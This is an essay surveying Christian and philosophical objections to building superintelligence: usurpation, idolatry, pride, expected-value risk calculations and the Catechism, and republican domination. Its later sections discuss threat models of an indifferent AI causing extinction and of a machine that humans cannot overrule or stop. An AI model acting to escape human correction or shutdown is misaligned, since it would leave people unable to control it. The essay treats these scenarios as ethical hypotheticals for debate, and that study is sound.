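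Benanti avoids this difficulty because he does not accuse anyone of usurping God's power. He asks for evidence of control and for public consent, and a machine without a soul could still get out of control. Hardev Singh Virk, a Sikh theologian quoted in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (Peters, 2025), is more vulnerable to it. Virk says that consciousness is God's gift to humans only, and that Sikh scripture does not sanction machines that act as superhumans. But his reason is that machines controlling human behaviour would be disastrous, which is a prediction about harm.

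Critics who accuse the builders of usurpation could say that trying is enough, just as a pretender does wrong by trying to take the throne even if he fails. This would apply to engineers who hope to create a mind, but not to an engineer who agrees with Ng that machines can never have a human spirit and builds a superintelligence because it would be useful. If critics persuaded engineers that machines cannot have minds, they could no longer accuse those engineers of trying to make one.

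Counterfeiting is a better comparison. A forger's banknotes are worthless, but he still usurps the state's right to issue money. Someone who makes a machine that passes for a person might similarly do wrong even though the machine is not a person. The forger's crime, however, depends on passing the notes off as real. The objection would therefore apply to existing chatbots that are presented as friends, but not to a superintelligence that proved theorems and was openly presented as a machine.

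Critics could instead drop the question of minds and object to the machine's power, which does not depend on an inner life. But they would then be arguing about danger and about who rules, and would no longer be claiming that building the machine is itself a theft from God.

Traditional belief about the soul adds to the difficulty. Many Christians hold that only God can give a soul, so even if a machine has one, its builders did not make it. Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, defends the theological objection that Turing dismissed. If that defence succeeds, and nothing without a soul can think, then the builders of a superintelligence have made something that cannot think, and they cannot be accused of making a mind.

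Catholic teaching on in vitro fertilisation suggests a reply. The Church accepts that a child conceived in a laboratory has a soul from God, but condemns the procedure anyway, partly because it puts the origin of a person in the hands of technicians. So people can do wrong by bringing a mind into existence even if God supplies the soul. But this reply works only if the machine has a mind, which most of these critics deny.

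Some theologians allow that a machine could be a self. Peters thinks it would be one only if it set its own goals and acted on them, which he considers unlikely on present designs but not impossible. He quotes Dorobantu, who sees nothing in Christian theology that rules out AI's one day becoming a person, and who thinks Christians would then have every reason to welcome their new neighbours. Peters also fears that people who created such a being and forced it to obey them would be slave owners. For a believer who shared this fear, better control would strengthen the objection to superintelligence, because the more completely people controlled the machine, the more it would resemble a slave. Answering the objection would take evidence that the machine had no self, rather than evidence that it was harmless.

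### Invention as a share in God's work

Many believers think the accusation of usurpation misunderstands what God made people for. In paragraph 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV presents human invention as a share in God's creative work. Peters has long defended a similar idea, using the Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner's phrase for human beings, "created co-creators". In this view, people are not God's equals, because he made them, but he made them able to bring new things into the world, so an inventor who does so is doing what God intended.

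Jonathan Barlow, a Presbyterian scholar of historical theology, finds support for this in Exodus. In the Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, he points out that God fills the craftsman Bezalel with his Spirit, giving him the intelligence and skill to make the tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary. Barlow even asks whether androids might be "a good gift of God".

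This answers anyone who thinks only God may make powerful new things. It is less effective against a critic with a more specific complaint, because people who share in someone else's work do so on that person's terms. The Israelites made the tabernacle from treasure they had brought out of Egypt, after using some of it to make the golden calf. Leo evidently sees limits too, since he writes fifteen paragraphs later that humanity must never be surpassed.

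In his 2025 paper, Peters is more concerned with what people would lose under a ban. He argues that if governments prevent superintelligence, people might never learn whether a machine can become a self, and he asks whether they can live without knowing. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could easily accept not knowing. The question is harder for a critic who objects even to a safe machine, because that critic would give up the discovery, and perhaps a new kind of neighbour, without gaining any safety.

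### Trusting a machine as a god

Critics who think AI has no mind can accuse its builders of idolatry without contradicting themselves. The Psalms mock idols because they have mouths and cannot speak, so a mindless machine is just what one would expect an idol to be. Chancey, in *AI Is Impressive. But It’s Not Transcendent*, an article for the evangelical Gospel Coalition, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

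1. Idolatry is looking to something other than God for what only God can provide.
2. People who want superintelligence look to it to end suffering, defeat death and govern the world wisely.
3. Only God can provide these things.
4. So the project is idolatrous, and idolatry is wrong however capable the idol is.

Chancey uses a very broad definition of idolatry. He applies it to political movements and to faith in progress, so a voter who expects too much of an election is also an idolater. This breadth has good biblical support, since St Paul calls greed idolatry, but it makes superintelligence one idol among many.

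Also, some of the builders probably do not look to the machine for salvation. Chancey has heard researchers at conferences speak of their work with what he calls religious fervour, but others presumably do it for the salary or because the problems are interesting. He could answer that a temple is still a temple even if its bricklayers work for wages. His objection would then depend on the purpose of the project as a whole, and AI companies describe theirs in many ways.

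Some things on the list are not God's alone to give. Christians take medicine, for example, and do not think that this insults God. Chancey mainly argues that no technology can cure sin, but few engineers have promised that it will. His best reply is that some researchers hope for a benevolent superintelligence that would govern people because people cannot govern themselves, which does sound like a remedy for sin.

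Even if all of this is right, the argument applies mainly to people who worship AI. Chancey relies on Isaiah 44, in which a man cuts down a tree, burns half of it to cook his dinner, carves the rest into a god and prays to it. As Chancey says, the only difference between the two halves is what the man decides to do with them. Chancey wants Christians to use AI for education, creativity and justice. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It* likewise argues that the idolatry lies in thinking of AI as a replacement for God.

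Wilson divides idols into two kinds. A statue of Baal has to be destroyed, but money, which people also worship, only has to be put back in its proper place, because Christians still need to use it. He groups AI with money, although he also says its makers are trying to create a god, which might seem to group it with Baal.

To condemn the builders, a critic would have to show that a superintelligence is more like the statue. The Ten Commandments forbid making idols as well as bowing down to them. In Acts 19 the silversmiths of Ephesus, whom Chancey compares to the technologists of Silicon Valley, grow rich by making trinkets for the worshippers of Artemis. Their silver differs from firewood in its purpose. A company that designed a machine to receive people's ultimate trust would likewise be making an idol, whatever else the machine could do, but a company that designed one to discover drugs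 would not, even if some customers came to worship it.

Some well-meant proposals look worse than ordinary engineering if an AI is judged by the purpose it is built for. The Christian Transhumanist Association worries that artificial general intelligence may become more powerful than people, and wants it to embody Christian archetypes such as the Good Shepherd and the "Wise and Loving King". Unlike a research tool, an AI modelled on a shepherd would be something for people to follow.

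Hanby, a Catholic philosopher, would reject the idea that a machine is morally neutral until someone decides to worship it. Nobody asked people whether they wanted smartphones, he writes, and those who refuse one now face serious disadvantages. By the time people can choose whether to rely on a superintelligence, they may already depend on it. This is a good reason to hold the builders responsible for the dependence they create, but it is a prediction about consequences, as is the fear that people will worship the machine.

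Idolatry does not require a superintelligence either. Hanby suspects that AI's mediocrity may make it more dangerous. Wilson asked the chatbot Grok to play the God of evangelical theology, and then to comfort a discouraged pupil as the Holy Spirit, and it did both. People also idolise doctors and their own children, and nobody concludes that we should do without doctors or children. Chancey, however, says that a more capable idol is more seductive, which would make superintelligence a stronger temptation than Grok.

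These arguments do not depend on whether the machine has a mind. Chancey says that an idol that could talk, see and reason would still be an idol, because someone made it. *Antiqua et Nova* goes further and says that people who worship AI are really worshipping "humanity itself" (quoted in Aleteia, 2025).

### "Never be replaced or surpassed"

Leo's statement that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" comes from paragraph 126 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. A critic could build an argument on it:

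1. Humanity must never be surpassed.
2. A superintelligence would outperform all humans at most or all cognitive tasks.
3. Anything that outperforms humans in this way surpasses humanity.
4. So nobody should build a superintelligence.

Whether outperforming people is the same as surpassing humanity depends, for Christians, partly on what the image of God consists in.

Christians have often located the image of God in the intellect, and the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) still calls intelligence "an essential aspect" of it. The Vatican means more by intelligence than skill at cognitive tasks. If it didn't, Leo's sentence would forbid building a superintelligence. In a passage that Peters quotes, *Antiqua et Nova* distinguishes step-by-step reasoning from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth. Hanby takes the same idea from Aquinas, who held that to understand something is to read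 what is inside it, and he thinks that AI has separated intelligence from intellect. A machine could then beat every human at every test without having any part of the image. So if machines understand nothing, this argument gives even a Christian who locates the image in the intellect no reason to forbid superintelligence.

Angels raise another difficulty. Aquinas thought that angels have better intellects than people and in that respect resemble God more closely. Christians who agree with him already believe that some creatures are cleverer than they are, and do not think this wrongs humanity. The critic could answer that God made the angels, whereas people would be making their own superiors. But then the complaint is that people are doing the making, which is the accusation of usurpation again.

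Many modern theologians locate the image of God in relationship, meaning people's capacity to know and love God and one another. On that reading, a machine that was better at physics would not surpass anyone in what matters. In Leo's sentence, "replaced" would matter more than "surpassed", because people can let even a fairly simple machine take the place of a friend or a priest. The sentence would then be a better argument against companion chatbots than against a superintelligence that nobody confided in. If a machine could love God, as Dorobantu thinks possible, it might do so better than most people. But Christians believe that saints already love God better than most people do, and they do not feel wronged by that.

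Barlow thinks the image of God is largely the job of ruling creation on his behalf. On that view, Leo's sentence would forbid handing that job to a machine.

If "surpassed" means outperformed, the argument singles out superintelligence better than the others do. Calculators beat people only at arithmetic, medicine makes people healthier without outperforming them, and children who outdo their parents are still human. The argument also applies to building the machine, even if the machine has no mind. But it does not explain why being outperformed would be wrong. Cranes lift more than people can without drawing this objection, so the critic needs to say why thinking is different. The obvious explanation is that thinking is what makes people resemble God, but that applies only to a machine that really thinks.

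### One scale for humans and machines

Barlow believes that critics who worry about machines surpassing humans have already made the mistake of putting the two on the same scale, which he calls commensurability. His example is John Henry, the railway worker of American folk song who raced a steam drill, won and died. In May 2026 an intern named Aimé Gérard raced a humanoid robot at sorting packages for ten hours, and sorted 12,924 to the robot's 12,732. Barlow argues that anyone who takes comfort from that result has conceded that human dignity depends on output, and will have to defend that dignity again every time the robots improve.

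He finds a similar mistake in Christians who keep trying to prove that AI cannot really reason or create. Their arguments may be sound, but he expects useful robots to be more persuasive than philosophy. He believes people have dignity because God made them in his image and became human in Christ. He notes that angels also reason and speak, but God did not become an angel.

Christian critics who accepted this could admit that a machine thinks, if it does, without conceding anything about human worth. It would also defeat the argument from Leo's sentence, because nothing can surpass humanity in worth if there is no common scale of worth. But performance at sorting packages can be measured on a common scale, and the same may be true of each cognitive task, which is all that the definition of superintelligence needs. Barlow therefore gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would be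 safe, and people who fear it can agree with everything he says about dignity.

Brad Littlejohn, a Protestant writer on politics and technology, replied in a piece also published by the Theopolis Institute. He agrees with Barlow about the source of human worth, and describes critics retreating to "an ever-shrinking island of human exceptionalism" as each new model does what they had said no machine could. But he thinks people can hardly avoid comparing themselves with AI, because companies design it to imitate people and measure its success against human performance.

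Littlejohn connects this with the warning in Psalm 115 that those who make idols become like them. Ancient sculptors exaggerated the human features they valued most, and worshippers then measured themselves against the statue. He thinks students who use AI to get through school are beginning to accept that only output counts.

Building a machine to outdo people might be wrong in itself, if doing so treated them as nothing more than their output. Littlejohn does not take the argument that far. He mostly describes what AI does to its users, and concludes that using it is a temptation, though not one that Christians need to avoid.

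### Pride at Babel

Ng's comparison with Babel also contains an argument about the builders' motives, which does not depend on what they are making:

1. It is wrong to undertake a project in order to glorify yourself and be independent of God.
2. The builders of Babel did this, and God stopped them.
3. People who are building superintelligence have the same aims.
4. So what they are doing is wrong.

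Chadwick suggests that pride of this kind is wrong because of what it leads to. The Greeks warned against hubris because the gods punished it, and she thinks the modern equivalent is that people who go beyond earlier human limits cannot foresee the results. If she is right, evidence of safety would answer the charge. Kirkham replies that Chadwick has the order wrong, since the gods punished hubris because it was a vice. Stealing a pie is wrong because it is greedy, she says, whatever the risk of getting caught. She also points out that playing God is still playing God when it turns out well. In a British survey she cites, 70 percent of respondents called genetic engineering in food production morally wrong but only 27 percent called it frightening, so fear was evidently not the only reason for their disapproval.

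Barlow disputes the reading of Babel as a story about technological hubris. In his view, the builders' offence was refusing to spread out and fill the earth as God had told people to do, and God did not mind the size of the city or its new building methods. Interpreters who find technological hubris in the story, he says, imagine God as something like the Greek gods, who kept good things from people to hold them in their place. But the builders do say they want to make a name for themselves, so pride is at least part of the story. Barlow's reading could also support a warning against Ng's singleton, which would gather the world's decisions into one machine and so is the nearest modern equivalent of gathering everyone in one place. That warning would not apply to several superintelligent systems in different hands.

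The charge of pride has been a poor guide to which technologies are wrong. Kirkham reports that Tertullian, a Christian writer of around the year 200, thought dyeing cloth was a sin against God but weaving it was not. Puritans later took up his argument and wore undyed clothes. In a seventeenth-century poem by Andrew Marvell, a mower complains that gardeners who graft fruit trees "vex" nature.

These examples suggest that people easily mistake new things for arrogant ones, though some new things may also be arrogant. The bioethicist John Harris goes further and says that nobody who takes antibiotics can object to playing God. Kirkham answers that parents may see protecting their children from disease as part of their proper role but think other uses of technology overstep it. The charge of pride therefore need not rule out medicine or having children. It can also apply to building a machine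 that has no mind, as it did to building the tower.

Today's builders may not all share the aims of Babel. Chancey criticizes the industry severely but thinks many of the longings behind it are good, such as the desire for wisdom and for a world without suffering. A critic might say that trying to make something superior to humanity is proud, whoever does it. Ng comes close to this view when she argues that the ultimate goal of AI should not be a machine that outperforms humans, and recommends tools that work with people instead. But it can be humble to seek help from something more capable, as a patient does when he looks for the best surgeon because he cannot operate on himself. Ng would probably reply that people should trust their Creator above anything they have made, but most Christians who have had an operation have trusted both God and their surgeon.

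## Arguments from the harm it might do

Many religious critics want to know how dangerous superintelligence would be before anyone builds it. They argue that it may do grave harm, and that people have a duty not to expose others to grave harm without a good enough reason. They conclude that nobody should build it while the danger remains.

An atheist can accept every step of this argument. Religious writers add reasons to think that the duty is stricter, and the possible loss worse, than an atheist might believe.

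### How great the danger is

In early September 2026 a leading researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than ten percent, Evangelicals Now reported. The best-known argument for expecting extinction comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a simplified version given by the British magazine Premier Christianity, if someone creates an AI that is smarter than all of humanity together and indifferent to people, humanity will die out because people will get in its way. The argument depends on the machine's indifference, so engineers could answer it by showing that their machine cared about people.

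The Christian scientists whom Evangelicals Now interviewed that month disagreed about extinction. John Wyatt, a research scientist in the AI Christian Partnership, thought the possibility "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if evil people controlled them. Watts, who had called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth, argued that machines could replace humanity only if they had robot bodies. Robots need electricity, he said, and people lived without it for millennia. He also thought that superintelligent robots would learn selfishness from the internet and would probably split into factions and destroy one another. Merrifield, though cynical about the companies' motives, accepted that AI "potentially endangers much". Wilkinson complained of hype from companies promising utopia and from politicians and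 journalists who fear Armageddon, and advised people to "tread carefully".

Watts's argument is not very reassuring. Amodei's essay on slowing AI down, described in the same article, discusses biological weapons made with AI's help, and a machine would not need a body to help someone release one. A war between superintelligent factions might also kill many people before the factions destroyed each other.

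Wyatt doubts that superintelligence will cause extinction but expects catastrophe, and the argument from harm requires only grave harm. His view does change what would count as evidence of safety, because if the main danger is evil people, proof that a machine always obeys its users would not show that it is safe.

Peters has a similar worry about governments. In AI and Faith's *Does Superintelligence Scare You?*, he describes a dilemma set out by researchers at the Center for AI Safety. A country that builds a superintelligence will threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and everyone if it loses control. The researchers propose deterrence, in which each state stands ready to sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead. Peters also wants countries to agree on guardrails in advance. A believer who shares his worry would need evidence about governments as well as machines before dropping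 the objection.

Catholics who work in technology have also taken the recent warnings seriously. Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic "answer engine", told Gina Christian of OSV News that the warnings were "reasonable" and "overdue".

### What religion adds to the duty

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the Church's official summary of doctrine, forbids "exposing someone to mortal danger without grave reason". It also teaches that people who unintentionally cause a death may still be gravely guilty if they acted without proportionate reasons. Good intentions alone would therefore not excuse AI engineers whose work caused deaths.

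Many secular people would agree with that rule, but believers can make it stricter by adding that human lives belong to God. The Catechism, in a passage about suicide, describes people as "stewards, not owners" of their lives. In his Christian Post column *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026), Joseph Mattera applies a similar idea to the whole species, writing that no corporation, government or scientist has the moral authority to decide whether humanity should continue to exist. If everyone alive voted to accept the risk, a secular critic might object only on behalf of future generations. A believer like Mattera could still say that the voters were gambling with something that was not theirs.

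The philosopher Stefan Riedener gives the fullest argument of this kind in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), which draws on Aquinas to explain what would be wrong with humanity causing its own extinction, apart from the deaths. Aquinas thought that people as a group, though not each individual, have a duty to continue the species, so extinction would be a failure that nobody could later put right. It would also show pride, because most such scenarios involve a technology that people wrongly thought they could control, and because people would be making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Finally, it would destroy the only bodily creatures that God made in his image.

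Riedener limits his argument to cases in which humanity dies out before another intelligence takes its place, and he leaves open whether the universe might become more valuable if "a more perfect form of reason" inhabited it. An AI that killed everyone might well outlive them, so his argument does not straightforwardly cover this case, though what he says about duty and pride still seems to apply. Whether creation would have lost its most valuable part depends on whether the machine had a mind. Critics who deny that machines can have minds have trouble accusing the builders of usurping God's power, but that belief lets them say that a world with only machines in it would have no bodily creature able to know God.

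Stewardship also concerns how people treat what God has entrusted to them. Christians for Impact's report *AI Risk* bases the Christian approach on stewardship and holds the makers of technology accountable for whether it serves humanity as God wills. In his environmental encyclical *Laudato si*, Francis (2015) calls the earth "this home which has been entrusted to us". He wants particular care for the poor, who have the least protection when things go wrong. Catholic social teaching gives priority to their needs.

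For Aquinas, prudence is the virtue of reasoning well about what to do. It includes foresight and caution, so a reckless person lacks it even when nothing goes wrong.

### A formula for acceptable risk

The Catechism allows people to create mortal danger for a "grave reason", which raises the question of how grave the reason must be. One way to answer is to calculate. Let B be the value of a safe superintelligence, L the loss if it causes a catastrophe, and p the probability of the catastrophe. Count not building as 0. The expected value of building is then

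(1 − p) × B − p × L

and this is greater than zero when p is less than B/(B + L). If B is 1 and L is 99, the limit is 1/100, or 1 percent.

Suppose Ruth, who signed the petition because nobody knows how to control such a machine, accepts these numbers and the Anthropic researcher's ten percent. The expected value is 0.9 − 9.9, or −9, so she opposes building. Engineers then convince her with evidence that the risk is only half a percent. The expected value becomes 0.995 − 0.495, or 0.5, so the same reasoning now supports building, even though she thinks a catastrophe would be just as bad as before and has changed only her estimate of p.

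The limit depends heavily on how large L is. Riedener describes a future in which humanity survives another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living a century, which makes 100 million billion lives. If a catastrophe would prevent all of them, and a safe machine would save only the ten billion people of one generation, then the limit for p is about one in ten million. If the machine would also benefit later generations, the limit is much higher. The calculation therefore depends on guesses about the distant future that nobody can check.

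Some believers might say that the loss of humanity would be infinite. If B is the benefit of superintelligence and L is the loss, the highest acceptable probability of that loss is B/(B + L). This gets closer to zero as L grows, and if L is infinite, any probability above zero is too high. Reducing the risk from ten percent to one in a billion would then make no difference. These believers would still be objecting to the danger, but only a risk of exactly zero would satisfy them, which is a problem if some risk can never be removed.

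If extinction counts as an infinite loss, not building superintelligence also has an infinitely bad expected value, as long as there is any chance that people would die out in a war or a pandemic that it could have prevented. Comparing expected values then doesn't show which option is worse. A believer could instead choose whichever option made extinction less likely, but that would depend on whether people are in more danger with the machine or without it, so evidence of safety would matter again.

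### Why many religious ethicists reject the arithmetic

John Paul II argued against the proportionalists that nobody can add up all the good and bad effects of an act, and his argument applies to this formula too. The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. A company's shareholders and customers might receive most of the gains (B), while people who had never heard of the company would bear some of the losses (L).

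The formula can also recommend things that many believers think are wrong. Riedener writes that utilitarians, who judge acts only by their results, would presumably have to kill an innocent scientist if that reduced the risk of extinction. Aquinas thought some acts were evil whatever their results, so his followers may not kill, lie or steal to prevent a catastrophe. A believer who treated the loss as infinite and relied only on the formula would have no such limit.

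Francis adopts a rule that requires no calculation, the precautionary principle from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992. In a passage that the National Catholic Reporter quotes, he writes that if objective information suggests a project may do serious and irreversible damage, people should halt or modify it "even in the absence of indisputable proof". He says this protects vulnerable people, who have little ability to gather evidence or defend their own interests. Applied to superintelligence, the rule would let the public ask a company to stop without first proving the machine dangerous.

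Francis does not oppose all new technology, and his rule allows people to modify a project instead of stopping it. But he does not say how strong the information about a risk must be before the rule applies. People can imagine almost any invention leading to disaster, so the rule needs a way to tell serious warnings from far-fetched ones, which is partly a judgement about probability.

Catholic ethicists also use the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Aquinas. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. Riedener finds three considerations in Aquinas's account: how good the intended result is, how bad the foreseen harm is, and whether the good could come about without the harm. He compares people who press on with dangerous technologies to a driver who speeds through a crossing to reach a faculty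 meeting on time. The driver means no harm but has not taken "due care", and for Aquinas that makes him in a sense guilty of homicide if a pedestrian dies.

Riedener thinks measures such as safety research and international agreements would reduce the risk of extinction without giving up much of the benefit of AI, and that Christians must therefore support them. He does not ask for a ban. But if he is wrong, and safety measures would not make superintelligence safe enough, his argument seems to support a ban until they do.

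The doctrine still needs some account of probability. Aquinas wrote that bad consequences do not make an act worse if they follow from it only by accident and seldom. Riedener says this cannot be right, because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they hit someone only one time in twenty. He points out that Aquinas lacked the concept of expected value, and he thinks people today would use it, or something like it, to interpret the doctrine.

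The evidence therefore still matters to ethicists who reject the formula. Anyone who asks whether the builders took due care, or whether serious damage may result, will want to know how likely that damage is. These ethicists may refuse to put a number on human life and still accept that engineers who had reduced the danger enough were no longer reckless.

### Whether there could be a duty to build

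The Catechism forbids exposing people to mortal danger and, in the same sentence, "refusing assistance to a person in danger". Catholic Moral Theology's *Catechism Commentary* observes that the second prohibition has much broader implications than its usual application to euthanasia. The Church applies that prohibition to famine, calling it a scandalous injustice when a society accepts mass starvation without trying to remedy it.

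People die every day of diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. A Catholic could argue that anyone who could build one safely but refuses is refusing assistance to people in danger. Concern for the poor supports the same argument if they suffer most from those diseases. So does stewardship, since in Jesus's parable of the talents the master condemns the servant who buried his master's money for fear of losing it.

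If B is 9 instead of 1, and L is still 99, the limit rises from 1 percent to a little over 8 percent. Not building may also do harm, which the original version counts as 0. If A is the value of the best alternative to building, the limit becomes (B − A)/(B + L). If people would suffer losses worth 1 without superintelligence, A is −1, and with B at 1 and L at 99, the limit doubles to 2 percent.

The best alternative may also be a good one. If less powerful AI tools could find most of the cures, A might be 0.6, and the limit would fall to 0.4 percent. Ruth would then have to oppose even the machine with a half-percent risk. Waiting is another alternative, since a safer machine built in ten years would bring most of the same benefits. But it would come too late for people who die in the meantime, and a believer who argues for delay has to accept responsibility for that loss, just as the builders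 do for the risk.

Riedener replies instead that the duty not to cause extinction is a perfect duty, one that people must always fulfil and cannot make up for by doing good elsewhere. Duties of charity leave more room for choice. A drug company may not secretly test a dangerous medicine on a whole town, however many patients it hopes to save. For the same reason, on Riedener's view, the hope of curing diseases would not entitle a company to endanger everyone.

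This reply is strong while the builders are being reckless. Once they have taken due care, they no longer violate the duty, so it no longer conflicts with the duty to help the sick. The duty to help the sick might still not require anyone to build a superintelligence, because people can help the sick in other ways, and many of the poor already die of diseases that doctors know how to treat. That would depend on how much good only a superintelligence could do.

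An objection based on harm can therefore reverse when the evidence changes. If the machine became safe and useful enough, the same concern for human life could become a reason to build it. Thomas, who thinks no creature should make such a machine, would see no duty to build it even then, because in his view the cures would come from a wrong act.

### Would God let humanity be destroyed?

Some Christians think God would not allow a machine to destroy humanity. Mattera writes that history ends with the victory of Christ, not with machines ruling over ruins. He cites Babel, where God stepped in, and Jesus's promise in Matthew 24 that God will cut short the days of disaster so that some people survive. Life, Hope & Truth's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* uses the same chapter to argue that humanity will come to the brink of extinction.

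A stronger version of the objection appears in the online discussion of *A theologian's response to anthropogenic existential risk*, an essay by a Catholic priest and doctoral student at Durham University. A reader who had left the Church pointed out that, according to the creeds, Christ will return to judge "the living and the dead". If nobody were alive, he could not judge the living. On this reading, Christians who take extinction seriously are doubting a promise from God.

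The priest replies that trusting God with the future was enough when no generation could do much to end humanity, but that this trust must change now that human beings can destroy themselves. He follows theologians who think the date of Christ's return is not fixed and depends partly on what people do. On this view, humanity might fail in its calling, as an individual can, and he sees no reason to assume Christ would return just in time to prevent it. His critic answers that the two cases differ, because scripture teaches that some individuals will be lost but nowhere teaches that humanity might die out before Christ comes back. The priest thinks theologians could work this out, but he does not claim to have done so.

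Riedener doubts that scripture gives much reassurance about extinction. After the flood, God promised never again to destroy all life by water, but that doesn't rule out other means. The Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war shortly before the earth disappears. He also argues that if believers could rely on God to prevent extinction, they could rely on him to prevent road accidents, yet Christians check their brakes as carefully as anyone else. They may hope that whatever happens has some place in God's plan, but that doesn't mean an accident won't happen. Jesus refused for a similar reason when the devil invited him to jump from the roof of the temple and let angels catch him, saying that people should not put God to the test.

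Even Christians who are certain that humanity will survive have reason to fear superintelligence. Mattera accepts that people could cause "enormous devastation" and mentions nuclear weapons. If God rules out extinction, the worst possible loss is smaller, but it may still be terrible. If it falls from 99 to 49, the limit for p rises from 1 percent to 2 percent, and a ten percent risk is still five times too high.

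God might also protect humanity through human choices. Another participant in the discussion said he had been certain he would finish writing his comment, and that he finished it because he kept writing. Similarly, a Christian may believe that humanity will survive, and that it will do so because enough people refuse to build superintelligence.

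## Being ruled by a machine: a harm, or a wrong in itself?

Suppose Ruth wants a ban on superintelligence because nobody knows how to control it. If she became certain that the machine would never hurt anyone, she would probably drop her objection, since she worried only about what an uncontrolled machine might do. Miriam, another member of the congregation, might still object, because she does not want to live under a power that nobody can overrule, however well it treats her.

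Miriam makes a domination objection, which resembles both of the other kinds. Like an intrinsic objection, it passes the safe-machine test, because proof that the machine is harmless would not answer it. Like an objection based on risk, it concerns a situation that building the machine may bring about, so engineers can answer it with evidence that people can correct and stop the machine. Thomas, who thinks no creature should make a superintelligence, would object even to one with a reliable off switch, but Miriam would not.

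We could call Miriam's objection consequence-based if we count subjection as a harm. That seems reasonable, but engineers would then have to test for subjection too. A machine that had never killed, injured or robbed anybody might still be harmful in her sense, just as a slave owner who had never done those things could be.

### The slave with a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an ancient Roman idea of freedom that explains what Miriam is worried about. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit argues that people are free only if they are not subject to anyone else's will, even a benevolent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of a master who has a legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom means not being interfered with, these slaves have a good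 deal of it, which seems wrong. Pettit also borrows Isaiah Berlin's picture of a free choice as a row of open doors and adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them, so that people can walk through the door they like only because the doorkeeper lets them.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says that one agent dominates another's choice if the first can interfere with that choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, and deceiving people about it. A superintelligence that could mislead anyone at will would therefore dominate people without using force. The power matters most when it covers basic liberties, such as speaking one's mind or moving house.

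On Pettit's account, making abuse less likely does not end domination. A slave whose master will almost certainly stay kind has less to fear, but he is still a slave. In the calculation of acceptable risk, building the machine was worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe was small enough. Pettit would say that this answers the worry about probability but not the worry about power. He also distinguishes an agent that has power over you from the possibility that such an agent might one day exist. A laboratory that might build an uncontrollable machine does not yet dominate anyone with it, so the objection to building one depends on a prediction about what the machine would be able to do.

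The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, thinks people mainly resent ranking below another person. Pettit illustrates the difference between their views with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were well-meaning and regretted the power the law gave him over his wife, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, but Pettit's would remain. Kolodny also holds that only a human being can be someone's superior in this sense. If he is right, a machine cannot make people its inferiors, though the people who run it can make others their inferiors.

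Critics who say that machines have no minds may wonder whether a machine can dominate anyone. Pettit holds that a dominator must be an agent aware of its power. But he counts any system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its representations of them, and this doesn't obviously require an inner life. A machine that represented its own power over people might be aware enough to dominate them. Benanti evidently thinks that something lifeless can rule, since he warns against setting up a "lifeless authority".

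### The pets of a friendly machine

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's account of freedom to argue that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. A pet can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow also expects people would pander to the machine, as cats and dogs do to the people who feed them.

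Sparrow argues that people ruled by a friendly machine would not be free just because it asked what they wanted and then did it, as civil servants are supposed to do for a government. Citizens can be free under a government because they can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Researchers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one.

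Sparrow then imagines a guarantee that the machine would never want to act against people. He thinks they would still be unfree, because it could act against them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case stretches republican ideas about freedom to their limits. To keep people free, he says, the machine would have to be incapable of acting against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. But if freedom requires the ability to challenge and remove a ruler, this design would not make people free either, because it would give them no more say over the machine.

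He concludes that we should reconsider researching AI at all if it might lead to superintelligence. This follows only if nobody could control the superintelligence, so his argument doesn't apply to one that people could reliably stop.

### Dominion, and whose servants people are

Believers have further reasons for refusing a master. An argument from Genesis 1:28, with its steps filled in, would be roughly this:

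1. God gave dominion over the earth to human beings and to no other creature.
2. They hold it in trust, so they may not give it away.
3. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule would rule in their place.
4. So it is wrong to build one.

Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) describes a statement of principles that comes close to calling rule by a machine wrong in itself. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, which speaks for Southern Baptists on public policy, released it with the support of about 65 evangelical leaders. They deny that people should ever use technology to "usurp or subvert" the dominion that God entrusted "solely to humanity". They welcome AI that informs moral decisions, but deny that people "can or should" cede their moral responsibilities to it. They say God will judge only human beings, both for their own actions and for those of their tools.

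If people cannot hand over responsibility, then under a ruling machine, however kind, they would still have to answer to God for decisions they no longer made. Pettit's account includes no similar objection.

The second step is the weakest. Landowners hire managers without giving up their land, so dominion must allow some delegation. The step is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that people may not give up their dominion irrevocably. Another weakness is that Genesis describes dominion over fish, birds and animals, and doesn't mention governing people. A critic of machine rule can answer that people governed by a machine would rule the animals only with its permission.

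The critic also needs to say why God gave human beings dominion. If he gave it so that somebody would look after the earth, evidence that a machine did this better would count in the machine's favour. If ruling is part of what God made human beings to do, such evidence is irrelevant, just as a parent is still the parent after learning that a nanny is better with children.

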